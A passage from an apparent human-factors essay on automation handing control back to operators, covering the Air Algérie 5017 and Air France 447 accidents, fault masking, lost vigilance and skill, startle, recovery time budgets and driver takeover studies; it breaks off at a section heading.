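The autothrottle estimated thrust partly from each engine's pressure ratio, which compares the pressure leaving the engine with the pressure entering it. The crew had not switched on the engines' anti-icing systems, and ice crystals probably blocked the inlet pressure sensors, first on the right engine and 55 seconds later on the left. The false inlet pressures made the calculated ratios too high. Because the autothrottle kept these false ratios below their permitted maximum, it supplied too little thrust for level flight.

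The aircraft's speed began to fall at 01:39:36, according to the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. The autopilot gradually raised the nose, which increased the wing's lift and held the altitude for five and a half minutes. In that time the speed fell from 0.775 to 0.561 of the speed of sound, a loss of more than a quarter.

Only the altitude was masked. The airspeed indicator displayed the loss of speed throughout, and the nose was visibly rising. SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014*, an aviation safety library's summary of the official investigation, adds that the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, was moving abnormally. The crew were steering around the storms and had spent nearly three minutes failing to reach air traffic control by radio. Investigators of earlier MD-80 events had also found crews who missed the same signs. (The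 MD-83 belongs to the MD-80 family.)

The aircraft probably began to shake at about 203 knots, as the airflow over the wing became unsteady. The stick shaker, a motor that rattles the pilots' control columns, came on at 200 knots. The aircraft stalled three seconds later. The autopilot stayed engaged for 25 seconds after the stick shaker started, and its logic allowed it to keep commanding nose-up beyond the stall angle.

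| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:39:36 | Speed starts to fall |
| 01:44 | Readings from both engines begin to fluctuate |
| 01:45:06 | Aircraft starts to descend at 203 knots, with an angle of attack of 9° |
| about 01:45:10 | Stick shaker starts |
| about 01:45:13 | Stall |
| 01:45:35 | Autopilot disengages at 162 knots, with an angle of attack of 25° |
| 01:47 | Impact |

By the time the crew had control, the aircraft was deep in the stall and trimmed nose-up, with both engines almost at idle. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the crew's inputs were mainly nose-up. The aircraft rolled left and dived into the ground. About twenty seconds before impact, the engines returned to nearly full power, probably because the ice had melted in the warmer air below.

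This ending combines decompensation with another pattern that Woods and Branlat describe, in which each part of a system does its own job in a way that harms the whole. The autothrottle protected the engines from excessive thrust that they were not producing, and the autopilot held altitude at the expense of speed. Dekker and Woods, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), call such automation literal-minded. Its actions are right for the world its model represents, but it cannot detect when the actual world differs from that model.

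Official investigators listed the autopilot's logic as a contributing factor, on the grounds that it worsened the stall and made recovery harder. They also asked whether the manufacturer could make the autopilot disengage automatically as a stall approached. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the FAA had already ordered an automatic disconnect for the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small twin-propeller aircraft, to force the pilot to take control before the autopilot trimmed the nose fully up. AIN asked why the FAA considered this important for the MU-2 and not for other types.

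If the autopilot had disengaged when the stick shaker activated, the Air Algérie crew would have taken control about 25 seconds earlier and at a much lower angle of attack. It is uncertain whether they would have used the extra time. They did nothing about the stick shaker while it ran, and their first inputs afterwards made the stall worse. Nothing could be recovered from the faulty cockpit voice recorder, so nobody knows how they understood the situation.

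The warning was also unusually late. Regulations normally require a warning at 7% above the stall speed, and the investigators found no certification document explaining why the MD-80 had a smaller margin. The speed fell by about 3 knots in the 4 seconds between the shaking and the stick shaker. At that rate, the stall came at roughly 198 knots, and a warning with the normal margin would have started near 212 knots, about 19 seconds before the stall instead of 3. That would have been early enough to prevent the stall, which is much easier than recovering from one.

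### The autopilot loses its inputs: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. The 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describes what happened next.

Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. At 02:10:05 the speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The flight control computers also switched from their normal mode to one without automatic stall protection.

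One of the two co-pilots took the controls. The aircraft had started to roll to the right, and he corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning sounded briefly just after the disconnection and then, from 02:10:51, continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

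The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was back at about 35,000 feet, descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The recording stops at 02:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. The probes had cleared long before that, and the ice had made none of the three speed displays wrong for much more than a minute. The BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall and that startle played a major part in their first reactions.

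At the start of this accident, the autopilot disconnected within seconds of the fault appearing, and the crew were alerted at once. The autopilot had not masked the fault by compensating for the blocked probes, and almost all of the reserve of control remained. The transfer was not bumpy in the way Comair's was, because the aircraft was close to level at a normal cruising speed with its controls near neutral. If the crew had kept the nose and the thrust about where they were, the aircraft would have kept flying. According to SKYbrary's summary of earlier accidents, the crew created the stall.

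The case for masking is stronger after the handback, because much of the A330's automation was still working. In the mode it had entered, the computers translated the pilot's sidestick movements into a flight path and adjusted the trim automatically. In about a minute the stabiliser moved from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 and stayed there. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds the nose up while the speed falls has to pull increasingly hard unless he retrims. The A330 pilot did not have to increase his input as the speed fell, so he lacked that physical cue.

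The stall warning could also mislead the pilots. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose somewhat, the speed rose enough for the readings to become valid and the warning returned. The right action therefore set off an alarm that the wrong action had silenced. This was a failure of the alarm, since the angle of attack was far from normal throughout.

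The accident is a poor example of decompensation, and people who cite it as a standard case of automation hiding a fault apply the idea too loosely. Control returned suddenly to a crew who did not know what they had been given, and who then caused an emergency that was partly masked.

### When to let go

| | Comair 3272 | Air Algérie 5017 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the autopilot did | Disengaged as the bank passed 45° | Kept commanding nose-up after the stall | Disengaged when the speed readings became inconsistent |
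| Correction before trouble was unmistakable | 14 seconds against the roll, after several minutes in ice | 5½ minutes of raising the nose | None |
| Aircraft at the handback | Rolling left, close to a stall, wheel 18° right | Stalled, trimmed nose-up, engines near idle | Close to level, at cruising speed |
| From handback to the end | 16 seconds | About 1½ minutes | 4 minutes 23 seconds |

Comair 3272 and Air Algérie 5017 suggest that automation should hand over control earlier, while the aircraft is still easy to fly. Air France 447 counts against this, because its crew took over the aircraft in the best condition of the three, with the most time to recover, and still crashed.

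One fatal accident doesn't show how such handbacks usually end. The BEA examined 13 other episodes of faulty airspeed on A330s and the closely related A340s. Apart from some deliberate descents, those aircraft mostly stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude. Crews therefore seem normally able to manage an early handback of an aircraft in good condition, even without much idea of the cause. There is no comparable record of crews managing a handback like the one on Comair 3272, where the aircraft was nearly upside down within two seconds.

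Early disengagement also has a drawback. The autopilot may be correcting a disturbance that would have passed, and if the designer sets the threshold too cautiously, crews will repeatedly have to take over a working aircraft, often at a busy moment. The MU-2 order avoids most of this problem because it applies to a condition in which further correction is harmful. Once the wing is at its critical angle, raising the nose no longer helps. The case for disengaging is weaker when the controller is saturated but still helping, as with the tank's valve at minute 60. In that situation, it is better to keep the valve open and alert someone.

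### Eighteen events re-examined

Three accidents can illustrate the argument, but they are too few to show how common its mechanisms are. In a 2025 study, Michael Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods (2025) summarises the study's method and findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a set of slides for a talk.

The study uses process tracing centred on the automation. Ordinary process tracing reconstructs an event step by step to find out what the people involved knew and did, and this study examines the automated systems just as closely. It follows how mismatches between the actual situation, the people's roles and the machines' roles develop and are resolved. The study's title refers to automation that "helped and hindered", so the aim was to trace both effects.

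One group of findings concerns interference. Automated systems can hide one another's misbehaviour or wrong settings, and can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to deal with a worsening situation. A system that compensates for another's misbehaviour can also bring the aircraft into an unusual state from which recovery is even harder. This closely matches Air Algérie 5017, where the autopilot compensated for the autothrottle. The controller in the tank masks a physical fault, but in a modern cockpit the masked fault may come from another controller, so a pilot who identifies one system's odd behaviour may still have to find the system that caused it.

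The study links late transfers of control to how the automation is managed as a whole. A crew may not know which system has authority over which function, because the arrangement can change without a clear announcement. Difficulty in changing it can then lead to what Woods's summary calls "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". On Comair 3272, the autopilot disconnected at its limit. The study describes a second route to a bumpy transfer, in which a crew may want to take over sooner but be slow to work out which systems to switch off, and in what order. It regards pilots as central to resolving misbehaviour by reconfiguring the automation.

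According to the findings on tempo, crews find it harder to respond when a situation develops quickly, and misbehaving automation can itself speed the situation up. Automation can also misbehave during a busy phase of flight, when the crew have less time to diagnose the problem than they expected. Comair 3272 fits this closely, with a turn, a speed reduction and a change of autopilot mode all within the final half-minute. Air France 447 fits only in part, because it was in cruise, normally the quietest phase of a flight, and the tempo rose after the handback.

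These findings show that each mechanism occurs, but not how often. Almost all of them are worded as "automated systems can", and the eighteen abnormal events studied leave out flights on which automation corrected a problem and nobody filed a report. The study also shares much of its vocabulary with Woods's theory, so its agreement with that theory is weaker support than an independent test would be. It is more useful as a guide to where investigators should look. In all three accidents described here, an inquiry that begins with the pilots' last actions will find a late or mistaken response. If it also traces the automation on Air Algérie 5017, it will find that one automated system quietly compensated for another for five and a half minutes.

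## What operators lose while they are out of the loop

When an operator responds late or wrongly after automation hands back control, the causes often began hours or years earlier. While automation runs a system, the person monitoring it becomes less attentive to rare events, loses track of what the system is doing, and loses some of the skill needed to take over. The operator can also lose composure in the seconds after the automation disengages. Researchers have mostly studied these losses separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

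### Attention to rare events

Bainbridge concluded from studies of vigilance (sustained attention to rare signals) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

Operators monitor automation less closely partly because their checks so rarely reveal a fault. Suppose an autopilot develops a serious fault once in 10,000 hours. A pilot who flies 620 hours a year will meet that fault about once in 16 years, and nearly all of the pilot's other checks will show normal readings. Masking makes this worse because the checks that should reveal a growing fault also show normal readings.

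Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, measured how often pilots' minds wandered. They put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. The pilots answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for the flight more generally, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything else. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time. This fell to 11.7% when they moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and to 6.9% when they flew by hand without one.

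Mind wandering did no obvious harm at the time. Pilots whose minds wandered more did not stray significantly more often from their assigned course, altitude or speed, whichever equipment they were using. Some mind wandering may even be a sensible use of spare time. But the 20% figure is probably low for an ordinary flight, because asking pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about probably kept their minds from wandering as much.

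Operators can also pay attention to the wrong part of the job. The captain of China Airlines 006 was concentrating hard on the airspeed while the instrument next to it showed the bank angle growing. His answer to a thought probe would have been scored as fully on task.

Findings from driving are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviews research on cars that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Some studies found that the automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more often. Drivers differ from airline pilots in training and motivation, so figures for one group don't apply directly to the other.

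### The running picture

An operator can be wide awake and still not know what the system is doing, what that means, or what it will probably do next. Human-factors researchers call knowing these things situation awareness. They often measure it by freezing a simulation and asking the operator about current values.

Operators who control a system keep their understanding of its state current almost as a by-product. A driver who turns the wheel expects the car to respond by a certain amount, and notices if it responds by less. Someone watching an automatic system makes fewer such predictions, and so has fewer chances to find that one is wrong. The observer also misses how much effort the controller is making, which is where the evidence of a fault lies when the automation masks the fault by compensating for it.

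Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea by having an expert system, a program built to advise on decisions, partly or fully take over a navigation task. When the system failed, operators took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much control the operator had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris inferred from the pattern of results that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information, which fits the driver and the steering wheel.

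Their finding encouraged designers to look for a middle setting. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the hope that a medium degree of automation would bring most of the benefits while keeping the person partly in the loop. But results varied. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a follow-up with 30 participants and a different control task, situation awareness tended to improve with more automation. One possible reason is that automation frees attention, which a person with nothing else to do may use to watch the system.

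Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has worked on automation since the 1970s, calls the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The claim rests mainly on their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, on which Onnasch was lead author.

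The meta-analysis ranked systems by degree of automation. It divided the work into successive stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later stage. For each experiment, the group then calculated the correlation between the ranking by automation and the ranking on each outcome. A value of +1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no relationship. A negative value is therefore a bad result for performance and situation awareness but a good one for workload.

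| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures support the lumberjack effect, but they measure only how consistently each outcome rose or fell, not by how much. A one-second delay and a one-minute delay would count the same if both were statistically significant.

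The group's most useful finding for designers concerns the step from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared systems on either side of that step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, which suggests letting the machine diagnose and leaving the decision to the person. But judging by the values the group lists for each experiment, only two of the six that made this comparison measured performance after a failure. The advice is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but two experiments are little evidence for it.

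### The objection from the control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have run realistic simulator studies of process control for some twenty years, doubt that any of this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. More automation was associated with better routine performance in one of those four, worse performance in another and no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. So the meta-analysis offers little support for the lumberjack effect among trained operators, although four studies with mixed results can hardly refute it either.

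*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews worked through procedures with a computerized system set to four degrees of automation, one of which was fully manual. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown involved the same valve again, and the crew had to isolate it quickly to avoid losing coolant. More automation did not significantly slow the crews or worsen their handling of the fault, and their situation awareness improved.

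Wickens and Onnasch's group replied with five objections. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had given that little weight. The measure of situation awareness was doubtful because it asked operators how important various plant readings were, and an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, the failure was in a plant valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation.

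Jamieson and Skraaning have answered some of these criticisms. When they added data from two more scenarios to raise the statistical power, they still found no effect on response time or task performance. They suggest that the crews may have felt out of the loop because the system was new to them. They also argue that nobody has a properly validated measure of situation awareness for process control. That is a fair point, but it applies to their own measure too, which makes the reported rise in awareness the weakest part of their case.

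The objection about the valve matters less for masking than for the lumberjack effect. When automation hides a fault, it is usually working as its designers intended, and the fault is in the plant, as it was here. This experiment differs from a masked failure because the automation did not compensate for the stuck valve. It could not proceed to the next step, so it stopped, which gave the crew a reason to look. Trained crews may cope well with automation that visibly stops, but the nuclear experiment does not show how they would cope with automation that keeps compensating for a fault.

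### Skill of hand and skill of mind

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills, such as keeping track of position, had deteriorated significantly.

Airline pilots are a different case because they fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. The 16 pilots whose thoughts Casner and colleagues sampled averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, and the study mainly tested what they could still do without the automation.

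The 16 pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet when the group flew an arrival that way, they went off course on just 1 of 48 assignments. Their main weakness was speed control after an abandoned landing, a hectic phase of flight. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 assignments.

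The pilots did much worse at navigation. The experimenters had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which stores the route and moves from one leg to the next automatically. All had learned this early in their training, and none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. After that, four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after the abandoned landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others had mostly lost track of where they were in the procedure and what had to happen next, which the computer normally handles.

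The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. The co-pilot was in on the experiment and would not point anything out.

| Pilots, out of 16 | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | Blocked airspeed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
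| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Suffered the consequence | 12 left their altitude | 6 left their heading | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to act on it in time. All five pilots who never checked another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. In the blocked-airspeed failure, the same kind of fault that began Air France 447, half the pilots had sorted out the problem by the second stall warning, while the other half triggered between 4 and 13 warnings each. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

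Pilots who had reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that a pilot who follows along mentally while the computer navigates is still practising, whereas one who sets the computer and forgets about it is not. If they are right, inattention delays the takeover when the automation fails and also weakens, over the years, the skill needed for it.

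Testing 16 pilots once cannot establish this explanation. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might both daydream and make mistakes. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers or compared them with pilots who fly without automation, so the experiment shows what they could not do, but their past ability is assumed from their own reports of their training.

Newer evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They compared only examinations done without the tool, in the three months before the centres adopted it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients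 before adoption and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so it can show that unaided detection was lower after the tool arrived, but not that the tool caused the fall. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The doctors' workload may have changed, and the study had no comparison centre without AI over the same months. Even if the tool was responsible, the figures don't show whether doctors became worse at spotting growths or got used to looking less carefully. The difference would matter a great deal at a handback, because the habit of looking carefully might return as soon as someone says the tool is off, while a lost skill needs retraining. Three months seems a short time for experts to forget how to see something, which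 makes a change of habit somewhat more likely.

Pilots report a similar worry about themselves. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) analysed 496 first-hand pilot reports submitted to NASA's incident database between 2017 and 2024. The problems included loss of skill, distraction and dependence on the automation. These reports are good evidence that the problem exists, but they cannot show how common skill loss is, because pilots do not file reports about skills they did not need.

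### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex. A loud bang or a violent jolt makes people flinch and interrupts what they are doing, usually for no more than a few seconds. Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected, and it can happen without any bang or jolt, as when a pilot turns a dial and nothing changes. It lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits. Stress makes an explanation harder to find, and not finding one adds to the stress.

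An engine explosion is likely to cause both. Masking mostly causes surprise, because the gauges read normal right up to the collapse.

Much emergency training removes the surprise. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 experiment in which Casner, Geven and the airline pilot Kent Williams gave 18 working 747 pilots emergencies they had already trained for. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, summarizes the experiment as showing that pilots could struggle when an emergency came unexpectedly and in an unfamiliar form, and that their responses varied greatly. A pilot who knows before a training session that an engine will fail practises the response, but gets little practice in recognizing that it is needed. This may be why, in the later experiment on flying skills, pilots whose airlines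 had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise more cleanly. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in a moving simulator. Each then had to recover from one expected and one unexpected stall, which allowed the two recoveries to be compared for the same pilot. *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, the conference paper on the experiment, reports that pilots had significantly more trouble following the standard recovery steps when surprised. They had practised those steps just beforehand, so lack of recent practice can't explain the difference. Volunteers in a simulator experiment are presumably somewhat on their guard, so a real stall after hours of quiet cruising could well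 be harder to recover from.

A European project led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and its German counterpart, DLR, tested crews in more realistic scenarios. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes the first, which twelve crews flew in NLR's simulator, set up as a 747. They were approaching an airport with limited fuel when a change in the weather forced them to abandon the landing. Air traffic control gave them a new heading, but the autopilot did not respond when the pilot dialled it in, so the crew had to fly by hand. Then birds struck the aircraft. One engine failed and two others began to surge, making alarming noises that stopped if the crew reduced power.

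The researchers had expected the crews to find the scenario easy, but 67% of them used the procedure for several failed engines, although their training called for the one for surging engines. More than half went back to the runway they had just left, where they now had a tailwind. Eight other crews flew a similar scenario in DLR's Airbus A320 simulator. Only three stabilized the engines, and two flew the rest of the way at idle thrust. Some crews forgot the landing checklist.

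Every crew landed, which counts in their favor because the scenario was designed to be confusing, and several of their choices were defensible for someone short of fuel with failing engines. Unlike Landman's experiment, this one had no group that faced the same events with warning. Some of the mistakes may also have come from the number of things going wrong at once. Still, the crews mostly flew adequately but had trouble deciding what had happened and what to do about it, much like the 16 pilots without their navigation computer, and a single stall does not capture that difficulty.

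Woltjer and colleagues have since re-analysed those twelve crews together with ten more who flew an Airbus A330 scenario with an overheating engine, a lightning strike and an automatic throttle that worked only in some modes. The crews who did well moved often between immediate flying and longer-term planning. When a whole crew is absorbed in holding the heading, nobody checks whether the chosen runway is still suitable.

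Some airlines now teach pilots a short routine for the first moments after a surprise. In one simulator study that the Flight Safety Foundation describes, the routine was to put the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, work out what was wrong and only then decide what to do. This order suits a pilot who has just lost track of the situation, because the first three steps need no diagnosis. *Recovery from startle and surprise*, which surveyed pilots about such methods, reports that researchers had previously tested them only in simulators. The routine depends on those three steps being safe whatever has gone wrong, and on the aircraft still responding to them. The pilots of Comair 3272 would have had to start levelling the wings within about two seconds.

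## Whether there is time to recover

A pilot who needed five seconds to work out what was happening would have lost Comair 3272, however skilled he was. Recovery is a comparison between two lengths of time. The time budget runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point after which no action can prevent the loss, and it has to be longer than everything that must happen in between:

time budget > time to notice + time to regain the picture + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the system to respond

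The last term is easy to forget, but a car still needs some distance to stop after the driver presses the brake. Also, adding the terms is only exact if the steps are sequential, and in practice they overlap. A trained operator can sometimes act before diagnosing anything, as pilots do when they put the nose on the horizon after a surprise.

Masking leaves less time to recover because the operator gets a usable sign of the failure later. In the leaking tank, it cut the operator's time from 80 minutes to 20. People can also disagree about when the time starts. On China Airlines 006, it starts about a minute earlier if the turned control wheel counts as a usable sign.

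Masking lengthens most of the other terms too. The operator is slower to notice the fault, and his last picture of the system is out of date. By the time he looks, several quantities have drifted, and he has to work out which changes came from the fault and which from the controller's response to it. He also has to make a larger correction, which takes longer.

Automation can also reduce the time available for recovery even when it hides nothing. In *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Shorrock and Straeter (2004) write that fast, complex automation and denser traffic leave air traffic controllers less time to deal with a disturbance. Increasing capacity is one of the main reasons for automating, so an organisation may use up the safety margin by adding traffic and then find that a person cannot manage that traffic when the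 computer fails.

Shorrock and Straeter's report is the basis for the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT), a method for predicting how controllers would cope with a fault in a new system. An analyst works through the context, the cause, the problem itself, its effects and how long the system is exposed to them, the recovery process and the outcome. They built RAFT from published research and interviews with thirty air traffic staff at European centres. They suggested checking its predictions against how well people recover in simulators, and recommended further work to test and refine it. In its 2004 form, RAFT was a good way to get designers to ask about recovery, but its predictions had not been shown to be accurate.

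### The point of no return

A system can recover from a state if at least one available action still leads to safety. The point of no return is the edge of the set of all such states.

A car approaching a stationary lorry makes a simple case, because two numbers describe it: the speed v and the distance d to the lorry. Suppose the driver cannot steer around the lorry, and the brakes can slow the car by at most a metres per second every second. The car can stop in time only if

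d ≥ v² / (2a)

How alarming a situation looks is a poor guide to whether anyone can still recover from it. At 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, a car with good brakes on a dry road (a = 8 m/s²) needs about 82 metres to stop. A driver 100 metres from an obstacle can still stop, but at 75 metres a collision is certain, even though the car is undamaged and every instrument reads normally. China Airlines 006 was upside down but could still recover because it had several miles of height to lose.

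A weaker actuator shrinks the set of safe states because it removes actions without adding any. A driver with strong brakes can match the effect of weak ones by pressing more gently, so every state that is safe with weak brakes is also safe with strong ones. Some states that are safe with strong brakes are unsafe with weak ones. With brakes at half strength (a = 4), the car needs 163 metres to stop, so the driver 100 metres from the lorry will hit it. An empty lane beside the lorry enlarges the set because it adds an action.

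Masking can therefore move the point of no return without anyone knowing. Suppose the brakes overheat on a long descent and lose half their strength while the automation is holding the car's speed. The automation brakes harder to keep the speed constant, and the driver feels nothing unusual. If a lorry is stationary at the bottom of the hill, the point of no return is 82 metres farther from it than the driver believes. At 130 km/h, that leaves the driver 2.3 seconds less to respond.

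### Fast failures and slow ones

Bainbridge gave rules for who should respond to a failure, based on how much time it leaves. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, she called for a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said they should not build the process.

For failures that are a little slower, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. By braking from 130 to 90 km/h at the first sign of something odd, a driver more than halves the distance the car then needs to stop, whatever the trouble turns out to be. According to Bainbridge, operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator for this to work, and designers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the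 practised responses cover every kind. If a response takes more actions than one person can perform in the time available, the automation should perform some of them.

Bainbridge would leave a shutdown to the operator only if the process can wait several minutes while he or she works out what is happening. One of her observations suggests that even several minutes may be barely enough. In manually run plants, operators often came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to take over suddenly, without this preparation, can act only on minimal information.

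Bainbridge's example of a system with very fast failures was a pressurised water reactor "rather than an aircraft". Comair 3272 is a reason to doubt that division, and how fast a failure is depends on more than the type of machine. The tank's leak is slow, but masking leaves the operator only twenty minutes. A steeper leak or a smaller tank would leave him seconds. Designers who apply Bainbridge's rules should therefore classify a failure by the time left after its first usable sign. By that measure, masking can turn a slow failure that a human could diagnose into a fast one that needs an automatic response.

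### How quickly drivers take over

Driving researchers have measured takeovers far more often than anyone else. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car, often watching a film or playing a game, until the car signals the driver to take over or a hazard appears on the road. Takeover time runs from that moment until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

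The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. Their overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown, so those drivers didn't need to take over quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause than comparing one experiment with another.

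| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight only | 1.41 seconds faster |

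(The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal each rest on five experiments or fewer.)

The first row explains much of the spread. Drivers who have more time take longer to respond, checking the mirrors and shifting in the seat before they take the wheel. A takeover time therefore reflects drivers' choices as well as their abilities, and a short one does not prove that the takeover was safe. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

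#### From touching the controls to driving well

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025 and found that researchers use different endpoints when measuring how long drivers take to take over. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, probably because the movement is largely reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure until the deliberate input, which depends more on the driver's understanding.

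The recovery continues after both moments. A driver who has turned the wheel by 2 degrees still has to avoid the obstacle, and may not yet have seen the car in the next lane. Liang and colleagues therefore set the time budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre itself. They describe an experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that met the researchers' target for collisions.

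Liang and colleagues also estimated a typical buffer from experiments that had produced a recommended time budget, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. These averages imply that reaching the controls takes less than a third of the time needed. But the 6-second figure is uncertain, because in eight of the eleven experiments they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those experiments show that 4 or 5 seconds is too short, but provide little evidence of how much time is enough.

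Liang and colleagues hypothesise that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They set out experiments to test this. They expect the decline to be mostly in comfort and efficiency, with safety levelling off. How long a budget is comfortable also depends on the driver. In a study by Yin and Pan (2020), older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

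#### Failures without an announcement

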